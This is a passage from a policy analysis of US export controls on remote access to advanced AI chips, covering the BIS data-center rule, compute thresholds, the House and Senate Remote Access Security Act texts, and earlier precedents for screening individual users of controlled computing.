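The new rule, section 744.24 of the EAR, applies the headquarters test to the data center's customers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that a data center will use them to provide a large amount of computing power to a company that meets the test. The bureau reviews applications case by case.

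Renting out a chip is still not an export in itself, but BIS has made the licence for the chip depend on who will use it. The licence requirement can also apply to chips already in place, because the EAR define an in-country transfer as a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country. If a Malaysian data center starts providing enough computing power to a Chinese company, the data center's owner or operator may therefore need a licence even though no chip has moved. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) adds that this holds even if the operator had no part in the original export. A company also cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign-made server, as it sometimes can with export rules when American parts make up only a small share of a product's value.

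Data centers that were already serving such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS is taking public comments until January 19, four weeks before the deadline, so operators will probably have to act before BIS responds to their objections. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's statements about the legal status of these earlier arrangements can be contested.

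BIS also named Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as countries with a high risk of diversion. Exports of advanced chips to these countries now need a licence, regardless of who the data center's customers are. Exports are exempt only if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files reports. BIS could add further conditions to these licences on who may use the chips.

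### How many chips is 12,000,000 TPP?

The rule applies when a data center provides more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100s. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. Perkins Coie cites the AI Diffusion Rule, in which BIS equated 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which gives the same figure per chip.

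Newer chips reach the threshold in smaller numbers. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them are enough. The example 512-chip job would exceed the threshold on B200s but not on H100s.

| Rental | Approximate TPP | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 512 H100 chips | 8 million | Two-thirds |
| 512 B200 chips | 18 million | 1.5 times |
| INF Tech in Indonesia, about 2,300 Blackwell chips | 83 million | 7 times |
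| Tencent in Japan, 15,000 B200 chips | 540 million | 45 times |
| ByteDance in Malaysia, about 36,000 B200 chips | 1.3 billion | 108 times |

(The INF Tech figure assumes that its chips were B200s.)

All three large reported rentals are far above the threshold, so BIS has set it low enough to catch the deals that prompted the rule. But TPP measures speed, and the threshold doesn't depend on how long a rental lasts. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model, on chips with the same TPP as the H100. A customer renting 750 such chips would stay just under the threshold and could use that many chip-hours in about five months.

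A customer might also split its rental across sites or operators. BIS counts "linked data centers" together, meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading a Chinese customer's chips across three connected buildings. If the customer instead rents 700 H100s from each of several unrelated operators and connects them itself, the definition fits less well, and each operator would see only its own share.

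It is also unclear whether an operator must add up the computing power of all its Chinese customers. BIS's explanation refers to access for "an entity", in the singular, while Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as applying to "companies" and suggests that operators consider keeping these customers' computing separate from everyone else's. If operators must combine the amounts, two unconnected Chinese start-ups with 400 H100s each would put a data center over the limit.

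### Which users count?

BIS worded the rule to cover more than the company that signs the contract. It applies to data centers that provide "direct or indirect access" to computing power "to or for" an entity that meets the headquarters test. ByteDance would have direct access if it rented chips from a Malaysian operator, and indirect access if it rented them from a Singapore reseller that had rented them from the operator. The word "for" should also cover a front company that runs the jobs for a Chinese company and hands over the trained model, even if none of the Chinese company's engineers log in.

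BIS's summary of the rule refers to companies and entities but does not mention employees, nationality or universities. Morrison Foerster and the law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, describe the test in the same terms. A person has no headquarters, so a Chinese citizen working for a German company in Munich can apparently use the company's rented chips without affecting whether anyone needs a licence.

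The measures could still cover an individual because of her employer's status. If an engineer at ByteDance's Singapore office starts a computing job, she is using computing power for a company headquartered in China, whatever her nationality. The test is thus almost the reverse of the deemed-export rule, which would not apply if she were American.

### What the data center must find out

BIS says data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must carry out "robust due diligence on their customers". They must look for direct or indirect ownership or control by "persons" in D:5 countries or Macau, and a person can be an individual. BIS therefore wants data centers to know about some individuals behind an account, but only those who own or control the customer.

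The ownership check covers more than the headquarters test requires. If an investor in Shanghai owns a tenth of a Singapore software company, the data center should find that out, but the company's headquarters is still in Singapore. The investor's stake is a reason to ask further questions, such as whether the company is renting for someone else.

The check can also miss the real user. An independent reseller in Singapore may have no Chinese owners and rent all its chips to a Chinese company. The data center would have to ask about the reseller's customers to discover this. It has some reason to ask, because a company cannot avoid "knowledge" by ignoring warning signs. A new reseller that wants 5,000 chips and won't name any customers would be an obvious warning sign, but an engineering firm that has a plausible website and rents 400 B200s would not be.

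The data center may also need to know what its customer is running. BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos a shopping site or social network shows each visitor, because it thinks they don't pose the same threat. ByteDance uses one for TikTok. But a recommender system can run on the same chips as a language model, so a data center that relies on the exemption will probably have to trust the customer's description, perhaps backed by usage patterns and a promise in the contract.

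### Data centers inside the United States

The rule does not seem to reach chips in American data centers. BIS refers in one passage to data centers "wherever located" but elsewhere to "overseas" ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as stopping companies from getting around the controls through "data centers in third countries". The legal mechanism also suggests this, since delivering chips from a US seller to Ohio is not an export, and an in-country transfer can happen only in a foreign country. Tan notes that BIS has no export authority over sales to companies operating in the United States, even subsidiaries of foreign companies.

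If a provider with linked sites in Ohio and Malaysia wants to export more chips to Malaysia, BIS might count the computing power in Ohio towards the threshold. That would give the provider a reason to watch its American customers too, though the Ohio chips would still need no licence of their own.

Chinese companies can therefore generally still rent large clusters in the United States under their own names. Before the rule came out, Tan warned that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage them to do this. In the Select Committee on the CCP's press release *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the rule as "an important step", which is a more accurate description than the headline.

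The US government might benefit in some ways if Chinese companies moved to American data centers. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, it can collect information from US cloud companies about foreigners abroad. Tan thinks this might let intelligence agencies observe Chinese AI development, but considers it an open question how useful that would be. The surveillance could also deter Chinese companies from using American data centers.

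### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could give BIS authority over American data centers. The House passed a first version of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a new version in April 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0, and the full House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins.

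Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons introduced a Senate version on December 17, 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Banking Committee. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reported on July 30, 2026, that the bill was still pending. The law firm gave it a meaningful chance of becoming law, possibly as part of the annual defense bill. The bill will lapse if it has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

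The House and Senate versions would both let BIS license "remote access" as well as exports, reexports and in-country transfers, but they define the term very differently. The House text is in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) and the Senate text is in the U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025).

| Part of the definition | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains access | "a foreign person" | "a foreign person of concern" |
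| From where | Anywhere "other than where the item is physically located" | The same, but also "outside the United States" |
| To what | Any item under US export jurisdiction | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
| By what means | "a network connection", including the internet or a cloud service | "a cloud infrastructure service", meaning IaaS |
| Level of risk | Use of the item "could pose a serious risk" | Use of the item "has demonstrated a serious risk" |
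| State of mind | Purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent | Not part of the definition |
| Duration of the authority | No end date | Ten years |

The Commerce Control List names the items that BIS specifically controls, including advanced AI chips, and leaves out EAR99 items such as most office software. The House bill that stalled in Congress in 2024 covered only items on that list. The House dropped that limit from the current version and kept the reference to any "foreign person", so the bill's definition is now broader.

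The Senate bill's term "foreign person of concern" covers three groups. The first is the governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, including the regional governments of Hong Kong and Macau. The second is entities that are located in one of these places, or whose headquarters or ultimate parent's headquarters are there. This test is similar to the one in the November rule, but the Senate list has only four countries, while Country Group D:5 has more than twenty. The third is any "person subject to the jurisdiction" of one of these governments, and it is the group that could include individual users.

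The Senate bill also gives examples of serious risk, all of which depend on what the user does with the chips. They include training a model that makes it substantially easier to build weapons of mass destruction, training one that can carry out automated cyberattacks, and conducting surveillance designed mainly to undermine human rights.

### Would the House bill cover a visa holder in the United States?

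Read literally, the House definition would cover the Chinese engineer in case A even if she worked in Texas and the chips were in Oregon, because it doesn't require her to be in another country, or even another state. The bill doesn't define "location", so her access might count even if the data center were across town. It would presumably not count as remote if she connected from inside the server hall.

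The same wording would cover a Canadian or German engineer on a work visa. Unlike the deemed-export rule, the House definition does not distinguish between countries and leaves any such distinction to BIS.

The main limit is that the Commerce Secretary must determine that "the use of the item" could pose a serious risk. But this finding need not concern the particular user. If the Secretary decided that using large clusters of advanced chips poses such a risk, the engineer's access would meet every part of the definition.

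The Senate definition covers only access from abroad, so it would not cover her while she works in the United States. It could cover her if she checked on her training job while visiting her parents in Shanghai, because she would then be outside the United States and clearly subject to the Chinese government's jurisdiction.

The result would be less clear if she did so from a hotel in Toronto. China claims some legal authority over its citizens abroad, and the US Commerce Department has read a similar phrase broadly before. In its separate rules on foreign technology in US supply chains, the department treats citizens of China and other "foreign adversaries" as subject to those countries' jurisdiction wherever they are, unless they are also US citizens or permanent residents. If BIS read the Senate bill this way, a Chinese citizen working for an American company's Toronto office would be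 a foreign person of concern at all times.

### What BIS would still have to decide

Latham & Watkins explain that under either version, BIS would have to specify which items need a licence for remote access, what the requirements are and how it will judge applications. BIS could limit the requirement to certain users or uses. For example, it could apply the November rule's headquarters test and 12,000,000 TPP threshold to American data centers. The engineer in Texas could then work as before, even under the House bill.

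If BIS instead chose to regulate individuals, it would have to decide whether the provider, the employer or the engineer applies for a licence, and whether that licence covers a single job, a year's work or a whole team. It would also have to decide whether a provider may rely on the account holder's word about who its users are. Tan expects that providers would have to verify that both "buyers and end users" were unrestricted or had a licence, which would extend their checks beyond the account holder.

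Both versions would also add remote access to the penalties in the existing law. BIS can already bar violators from exporting, and it could then bar them from remote access too. Such a ban could apply to a named individual, but it would be hard to enforce if that person then used an employer's account.

The Senate bill does slightly more than the House bill to address the costs of regulation. The Commerce Secretary would have to hold a public roundtable with industry and then, within a year of the bill becoming law, report on how to maximise privacy and minimise compliance costs for entities seeking licences. The House bill only requires the department to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations, including their economic effects.

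### How narrowly should the law define users?

Supporters of the legislation mostly talk about Chinese companies and the Chinese government. Representative Bill Huizenga told the House that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". None of the four members who spoke in the debate mentioned foreign employees, students or universities. One of them, Representative Michael Baumgartner, said the bill defined remote access as access by "foreign persons of concern" from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. That is the Senate's definition and does not appear in the bill the House was about to pass.

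Outside the chamber, supporters have used the same narrower language. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a hawkish Washington think tank, endorsed the legislation as a way to stop "foreign persons of concern". The Office of Senator McCormick (2025) explained the term as "those from" the four countries. Even that phrase could mean people who live in China, people who hold Chinese passports, or both. The supporters' arguments justify a rule about Chinese companies much better than a rule about every foreign user, so the breadth of the House text may be accidental.

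The large cloud companies seem to have said little in public about how the law should define a user. Tan reports that industry groups and foreign governments oppose such a sweeping new authority. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains that the companies stand to lose the basis of nearly twenty years of compliance work, the understanding that providing computing power is not an export. The article predicts closer scrutiny of cloud arrangements that involve foreign users, particularly those with possible ties to China. Latham & Watkins suggest that companies consider screening locations and network addresses, managing identities and keeping better logs "to more closely track who is using cloud resources".

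Tan sees problems with defining the covered customers either narrowly or broadly. If the rules cover only Chinese renters, providers must work out who is Chinese, and customers can hide behind shell companies and disguised network addresses. If the rules cover all foreigners, providers no longer have to tell a Chinese customer from a Singaporean one, but they lose much legitimate business and foreign governments object. Tan suggests starting with strict checks on Entity List companies and their affiliates, and auditing any renter that exceeds a certain amount of compute.

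Tan's argument is mainly about customers. When applied to individual users, the broad definition has another drawback, because it covers foreigners who already work for American companies. It also wouldn't save providers much work, since they usually don't know whether the person using a login is American.

The think tank IAPS focuses more on which kinds of cloud service the law should cover. It argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate bill is too narrow because it includes only IaaS. A Chinese company could train the same model on a managed platform, where the provider runs the machines and the customer supplies the code and data. IAPS wants to add such platforms but would keep the bill limited to the Commerce Control List, and it proposes no change to the Senate's definition of a foreign person of concern. It cites reports that Chinese companies might rent the equivalent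 of 670,000 H100s, which would increase China's access to advanced computing by about 60% in 2026.

The House bill appears to go further and include finished software that people use over the internet, according to both IAPS and Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. This would greatly increase the number of potential users, because hundreds of millions of people use AI models through an app or a website, while relatively few ever start a job on hundreds of rented chips.

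A 2026 order to Anthropic shows how unclear BIS's existing power over such services is. According to IAPS, the Commerce Secretary told the company that it needed a licence to export, reexport or transfer its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. The order relied on controls on military-intelligence uses, and it was unclear whether using a model over the internet counted as a transfer. Anthropic shut off access to the models, which suggests that it thought such use did count. IAPS sees the bill as an opportunity for Congress to spell out BIS's powers, so that the agency relies less on powers designed for other purposes.

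### The four cases under the rule and the two bills

The table assumes a job on 512 B200 chips, which is above the threshold in the November rule. For that rule, the chips are in Malaysia, because the rule would not apply to chips in the United States. For the bills, the chips are in Oregon, and the answers show whether BIS could require a licence, assuming the Secretary had found a serious risk.

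| Case | November rule | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Chinese engineer at a US company in the US | No | Yes | No, while she is in the US |
| B: Contractor in China for a US company | Probably not, if he works for himself | Yes, unless he is a US citizen or permanent resident | Yes, probably even if he is a US citizen |
| C: Beijing professor with a US university login | Unclear | Yes | Perhaps, but only when he logs in from abroad |
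| D: US front company for a Chinese firm | Yes, if the chip supplier or data center knows | Yes, for the Chinese firm and its foreign engineers | Yes, if the firm's engineers log in from abroad |

In case B, the computing power is for an American company, so the November rule probably does not apply if the worker is a freelancer. If he works for an outsourcing firm headquartered in Shenzhen, the American company is arguably giving access "to" that firm, even though the firm is doing the American company's work. Many companies use such firms, so BIS should clarify whether the rule covers this arrangement.

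The House bill would leave out an American contractor living in Shanghai because he is not a foreign person. The Senate bill would seem to include him, because anyone living in Shanghai is subject to Chinese jurisdiction in the ordinary sense. The Senate's approach makes more sense if the worry is that Chinese authorities could force him to hand over a model, because his American citizenship would give him little protection.

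In case C, the answer under the November rule depends on whether the professor's research counts as computing "for" his university in Beijing. It probably does if he is working on a project for that university, but this is less clear if he is helping his American host with a paper. The issue will rarely arise, because US universities normally run their clusters in the United States, and few could lend a guest 334 B200s.

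The Senate bill would cover the professor at his desk in Beijing but not in a borrowed office on the American campus. It might not cover him even in Beijing, because his access may not count as IaaS. Under the definition from NIST, the US standards agency, IaaS users can choose their own operating systems as well as their own programs. A guest who submits scripts to a university's job queue usually can't choose the operating system, so his login looks more like access to a managed platform. IAPS's amendment would probably cover that kind of access.

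In case D, the front company's American registration makes no difference under the November rule. If the front is a subsidiary of the Chinese firm, the front itself fails the headquarters test. If it is independent, the words "to or for" still cover the firm behind it. BIS's 2024 proposal on customer verification, by contrast, would have treated the front as a US person.

The Senate bill would not cover the Chinese firm's engineers if they moved to an office in California, because their access would no longer come from outside the United States. It would still cover engineers who stayed in China and connected through a server in California, but the provider might not be able to tell the two arrangements apart.

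## Which rules already reach the individual user?

At least four sets of US rules have required somebody to check individual users as well as the organisation they work for. They cover supercomputers, military technology, bulk personal data and the Pentagon's cloud systems. None of them makes a cloud provider check its customers' staff. The organisation that had to do the checking usually knew the users already, because it employed them or ran the machine.

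### Soviet-bloc scholars on university supercomputers

In 1985 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research, was spending $200 million on supercomputer centers at four universities. According to Physics Today's *Limits on NSF supercomputers stir furor on campuses*, the NSF wrote a clause into the contracts that barred citizens of China and the Warsaw Pact countries, the Soviet Union's military allies, from using the machines. The universities would have had to enforce the clause.

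The Pentagon's argument was much like the one for the Remote Access Security Act. If the United States refused to sell the Soviets a computer but let them use one on American soil, the Pentagon official Stephen Bryen said, it had "lost the whole export-control battle in one swoop". *U.S. to Try to Bar Aliens From Supercomputers* (1985), the New York Times report that quoted him, named Cornell, Princeton and Illinois as the universities that refused the clause. The fourth center, at San Diego, accepted it, but a private company had negotiated that contract.

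The universities objected to excluding scholars whom the government had admitted to the country, and to enforcing the restrictions themselves. Some academics also thought the danger was imaginary. They told Sanger (1985), in *Curb on Campus Computers*, that Soviet scientists would hardly reveal a secret military project by running it on an American machine, and could not get enough computing time anyway. But the State Department's declassified papers, *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985), record that scientists from the restricted countries had already received hundreds of hours on US supercomputers. Officials did agree that such users were unlikely to attempt military work if they expected someone to monitor it.

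The NSF backed down and replaced the clause with a promise to follow any future national policy. It dropped that promise too for Cornell and Illinois.

Meanwhile, an interagency group considered three ways to restrict these scholars. The government could use visa conditions to bar them all from the machines, bar them but grant exceptions, or let them submit work that the centers' managers would screen. Under the first option, universities wouldn't have to enforce the restriction, but a visa condition can't stop someone who logs in from abroad. According to the State Department papers, the third would put the burden on the managers, "which we assume would make them uncomfortable".

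The United States then had only 65 supercomputers outside the Defense Department, six of them at universities. Two of the privately owned machines sold time to any customer. The papers singled out such services as harder to monitor, because their operators knew their customers less well than universities knew their users.

The number of affected users also looked small. John Connolly, an NSF official, ran the names of 700 lead researchers through State Department computers and found two who might be excluded, both Czech, according to Physics Today's *APS opposes proposed restrictions on NSF supercomputers*. He called it "at most" a 1% problem, but he had counted only project leaders, and more than half of US engineering doctoral students were foreign. The same check would find far more people today if it covered China and included students. American universities had more than 120,000 Chinese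 graduate students in 2023–24, though most of them presumably never use a large cluster.

To avoid a ban, the NSF's director offered security measures that the centers had accepted. The centers would log each user's computing time and give the NSF a list of all users, and intelligence agencies could see the list. The universities were thus more willing to report everyone than to exclude a few people by citizenship. The director thought the main risk was an authorised user doing unauthorised work, which an identity check alone would not reveal.

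The American Physical Society still opposed any government control over who could use unclassified university machines. No president seems to have ordered a ban afterwards.

The issue came up again in January 2026, when FDD (2026), the think tank whose lobbying arm supports the remote-access legislation, described a loophole that could give Chinese universities with military ties access to American supercomputing resources. One of these universities was the National University of Defense Technology, which is already under US export controls.

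### Safeguard plans for exported supercomputers

The government had more power over exported machines because it could refuse the export licence. In 1984 the United States and Japan, then the only countries that made supercomputers, agreed on safeguards for exports to other countries (Johnston 1998, *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*). Buyers had to bar nationals of communist countries subject to Western export controls from using the machines. Japan also applied the policy at home, and by August 1985 it had refused about three dozen visas on this basis.

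India's purchase of a Cray supercomputer shows how intrusive the safeguards could be. India wanted to forecast the monsoon, while US officials worried about nuclear weapons and Soviet access to the technology. After a year of deadlock, negotiators reached a tentative deal in December 1986. The United States had reportedly dropped its demands that Americans operate the computer and make surprise inspections, according to *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* (The Christian Science Monitor). The governments signed in October 1987, according to *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* (Los Angeles Times). India's weather-forecasting center, NCMRWF, began using the computer in March 1989. The computer remained under direct US security until 1994, according to *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996).

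The safeguards seem to have worked at least once. Auerbach (1993), in *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*, cites an Indian press report that the center turned away scientists who wanted to run urgent calculations for a fighter aircraft and missiles. The center refused them because of what they wanted to compute. A nationality test would have let them in, since they were presumably Indian citizens and India owned the computer.

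A second Indian sale collapsed in December 1992, after officials in Washington had argued for two years about how to prevent misuse. By then India had built its own supercomputer, the Param, which it could use for nuclear work without restriction. It had sold the machine to 14 buyers, including two Russian institutes. Cray's spokeswoman said the US government had created a competitor. Gary Milhollin, who campaigned against nuclear proliferation, thought India's need to build its own machine vindicated the policy.

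In 1996 the government published a menu of 36 safeguards that it could attach to a licence, in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996). The bureau was the predecessor of BIS. Several of the safeguards concerned individual users:

- Nationals of seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, could not use the computer or have a password without US permission, and nobody could run work on their behalf.
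- Security staff, guided by the exporter's representatives, opened accounts, decided which users were acceptable and read the usage logs every day.
- A university had to set up a group of experts from the departments using the machine, which reviewed every request for computing time.
- Inspectors could examine the programs and data as well as the list of users.

China and India were not among the seven countries. A Chinese scientist could therefore use an American supercomputer in China if the license covered the work, but an Iranian colleague could not. Banks, insurers and other commercial buyers usually got lighter conditions.

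The checks could exclude people who were not under suspicion. The Hong Kong Observatory had to keep its Cray under constant camera surveillance and limit access to a handful of officers with security clearance. A senior forecaster told Tech Monitor that he could see the machine but not touch it.

The later standard plan, in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, banned remote use unless BIS authorised it, in which case the operator had to keep an audit trail of all users. The restriction applied to "computational access", which meant the ability to create, load or execute a program. Someone who only sent data to an approved program, as in a banking transaction, was exempt. The same distinction would separate people who start jobs on rented chips from the much larger number who use a chatbot. The House version of the Remote Access Security Act does not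 clearly separate these two groups.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) document *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*, which dates from 2004 or earlier, also required exporters to report where remote users were and how much access they would have. BIS sometimes required a signature for each remote site, but one person could sign for everyone there, and one signature could cover a large corporation. This practice supports the reading that "remote end user" in BIS's January 2026 chip rule means an organisation, not each of its engineers.

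The US Bureau of Industry and Security moved the requirement for safeguard plans to another part of the Export Administration Regulations in 2006, and the regulations still contained it in August 2026.

The evidence on how well the plans worked is poor. Commerce Department officials visited exported computers, but these visits confirmed only where a machine was, not how its owner used it, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998). GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) found that officials had completed visits to 104 of the 390 machines sent to countries of concern in the first year of mandatory checks. All 104 results were favourable, but an unfinished check had found that two computers might have gone to a military user. Most of the unvisited machines were in China, which had not allowed such visits before June 1998.

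The controls depended on a supercomputer being a single, conspicuous object. Johnston thinks they were effective until the mid- to late 1980s, because the machines were large, few in number and hard to run without the manufacturer's help. GAO's *Export Controls* (December 2000) judged the system ineffective, because countries could link many uncontrolled computers to get the same performance. BIS's 2026 rule partly addresses this by counting the chips in linked data centers together.

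### Military technology and past citizenship

The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) control weapons and the technical data for making them. The main test for individuals is citizenship, past and present. If a US company shows controlled data to an engineer who was born in China and is now only a Canadian citizen, the ITAR treat this as an export to both countries, and US policy is to refuse military exports to China. BIS's deemed-export rule would treat her as Canadian. Neither rule would apply once she had a US green card.

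The employer does the checking and must either keep the engineer away from the data or get a licence for her. Some employers have excluded too many people. In 2018 the law firm Clifford Chance paid $132,000 to settle a Justice Department claim that it had restricted a project involving ITAR data to people with only US citizenship, although the regulations also allowed permanent residents and dual citizens to work on it.

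Foreign companies faced a harder conflict, because checking the origins of their own countries' citizens could break local discrimination law. In 2008, Bell Helicopter settled a complaint in Quebec from a Haitian-born Canadian citizen whom it had excluded from an internship because of the ITAR.

In 2011 the State Department gave approved foreign companies an alternative, which BIS later adapted for deemed reexports. A company can share unclassified military technology with a regular employee of another nationality if the host government has given that employee a security clearance. Otherwise, the company can screen employees for substantive contacts with China and other prohibited countries, much as under BIS's version, and have them sign a non-disclosure agreement. A contractor counts as a regular employee only if he works full-time at the company's premises and under its direction. The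 contractor in case B would not qualify because he works from China.

The State Department can ask to see a company's screening records, but there seem to be no public figures on how many employees pass or how often the screening misses someone. A cloud provider could not easily use this method, because the employer is the one who can ask an engineer about her travel and other jobs.

Cloud services for ITAR data already divide the work in a similar way. AWS, for example, has separate American data centers called GovCloud, which US citizens operate. AWS screens the account holder, and only a US person may hold the account's master credentials. The customer decides who else gets a login and must prevent foreign persons from accessing controlled data.

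### The 2025 rule on personal data

The Justice Department's data-security rule, 28 CFR part 202, took effect in April 2025. It restricts access to Americans' sensitive data by people and companies linked to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela. For most data it applies only above a set quantity, such as the health records of more than 10,000 people or the genomes of more than 100.

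Under the rule, a foreign individual is a "covered person" if they live primarily in one of the six countries, or work as an employee or contractor for one of those countries' governments or for a covered company. Covered companies include those based in one of the six countries and those at least half owned from there. The Justice Department can also designate people by name.

Citizenship matters much less. Anyone in the United States counts as a US person, so the Chinese engineer in case A is not covered unless the Justice Department designates her. A Chinese citizen who lives in Munich and works for an independent German company isn't covered either. The Commerce Department's supply-chain rules, by contrast, treat most Chinese citizens as subject to Chinese jurisdiction wherever they live. The Justice Department's approach seems better suited to the risk of coercion, because the Chinese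 government can more easily pressure someone who lives in China or depends on a Chinese employer. But this approach doesn't account for other kinds of pressure, such as threats to relatives.

The duty falls on the American company that employs the covered person, hires him as a vendor or sells him the data. The rule bans most sales. A company may still employ a covered person, but it must follow federal security requirements that keep him from seeing the restricted data in usable form. Since October 2025, companies that do so have also had to verify whom they are dealing with, commission yearly audits and keep records for ten years.

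A company can apply most of these tests using its personnel files, but some results are odd. The professor in case C is a covered person in Beijing and a US person during a visit to the American campus, even though his employer is the same. The rule also exempts work done under federal grants and contracts, so it leaves out much university research.

The rule is too new for there to be good evidence of its effects. In the rule's first three months, the Justice Department gave low priority to civil enforcement against companies that were trying in good faith to comply.

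### Digital escorts at the Pentagon

In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. The department required people who handled its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft met this requirement with "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who entered the foreign engineers' commands for them.

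The engineers often knew far more about the systems than their escorts did. One escort told ProPublica that the escorts trusted the engineers not to do anything malicious, but "we really can't tell". At one contractor, a team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of requests a month from engineers in China. Microsoft said its staff and contractors followed government requirements. There seems to be no public evidence that any engineer abused the arrangement, but an escort who couldn't understand the commands probably wouldn't have noticed.

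Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for this work within days of the report. In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an outside audit and a separate investigation. In September, the Pentagon barred its cloud vendors from using staff in China and required better-qualified escorts and detailed logs for other foreign workers. In December, Congress passed a law barring people in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea from accessing the department's cloud systems directly or indirectly.

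The Pentagon could impose these conditions because it was the customer, and Microsoft could enforce them because the engineers were its employees. The users of rented AI chips usually don't work for the provider.

The episode also suggests that if a customer had to appoint an American to watch a foreign engineer train a model, the supervisor would need to understand the training code. Otherwise the supervisor would be named in the log but couldn't check the engineer's work.

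### Applying these tests to rented chips

The table shows whether each test would cover the users in the four cases if BIS adopted it for the 512-chip job. The table assumes that China is a listed country and that whoever checks knows the facts.

| Case | Past or present citizenship (ITAR) | Residence or employer (data rule) | Physical location (Pentagon cloud law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Chinese engineer at a US company in the US | Yes | No | No, unless she works during a trip to China |
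| B: Contractor in China for a US company | Yes, unless he is a US citizen or permanent resident | Yes, with the same exceptions | Yes |
| C: Beijing professor with a US university login | Yes | Yes, except while he is in the US | Only while he is in China |
| D: US front company for a Chinese firm | Yes, for the firm's Chinese engineers | Yes, except for engineers in the US | Only for engineers in China |

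The residence-and-employer test would burden American employers least, because it does not cover their foreign staff in the United States. A version of the test for computing should probably drop the exception for visitors such as the professor.

Scale is the largest practical difference from the supercomputer era. The government could negotiate over individual Crays, and a $10 million machine could justify its own guards. AWS has millions of customers, and most rent far too little computing power to justify individual safeguards. Large jobs are more manageable because relatively few customers rent 512 advanced chips for three weeks. The 1996 safeguards also let the government cap a machine's monthly computing time, and cloud providers could apply a similar cap using their billing data.

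The harder problem is that the account holder has the list of users. At an exported supercomputer, the security staff who opened accounts worked beside the machine, where the manufacturer watched them, and US officials could inspect their records. A cloud provider could demand its customer's list of users, but would have little to check it against.

This matters most in case D, where the front company can supply the names of real Americans. The 1996 safeguards addressed hidden beneficiaries by banning work on behalf of restricted nationals. Inspectors could open the programs to see what the work was, whereas cloud providers generally promise not to look at what their customers run.

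## What speaks for and against checking individual users?

Checking individual users makes the most sense for people the account holder barely knows, such as a guest researcher who logs in from abroad. It makes much less sense for employees and enrolled students, who would probably make up most of the people checked. Checks would also flag many harmless users for each culprit they found, and US discrimination law limits what employers can do without a government order.

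### How many people would a check cover?

Most computer science graduate students are foreign, according to the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, which covers PhD-granting departments in the United States and Canada. Its chapter *Doctoral Programs* reports that 57% of doctoral students are nonresidents, which roughly means students on visas, and that the status of another 14% is unknown. The chapter *Master's Programs* reports that 53% of master's students are nonresidents, even after total enrolment fell by about a quarter in one year.

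The survey does not break these students down by nationality. *STEM Talent*, from the US government's science statistics agency (NCSES), counts about 38,000 Chinese students among the 132,000 foreign doctoral students in science and engineering in 2025, or 29%. If Chinese students made up the same share of foreign doctoral students in computer science, about one in six of all computer science doctoral students would be a Chinese citizen. The share may be higher, because Chinese graduate students concentrate in computing and engineering.

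Far fewer established researchers are foreign persons, because many immigrants later get a green card or citizenship. NCSES reports that 57% of computer and mathematical scientists with doctorates who worked in the United States in 2023 were born abroad, but 71% were US citizens. The other 29% include permanent residents, so fewer than 29% were foreign persons. Across all science and engineering jobs, only 10% of workers with doctorates were on temporary visas.

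There seems to be no public count of Chinese citizens at American AI companies. Researchers instead count people by where they studied. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites a Paulson Institute study in which 38% of top AI researchers at US organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* traced more than 10,000 authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found that the Chinese-educated share of those working in the United States rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025.

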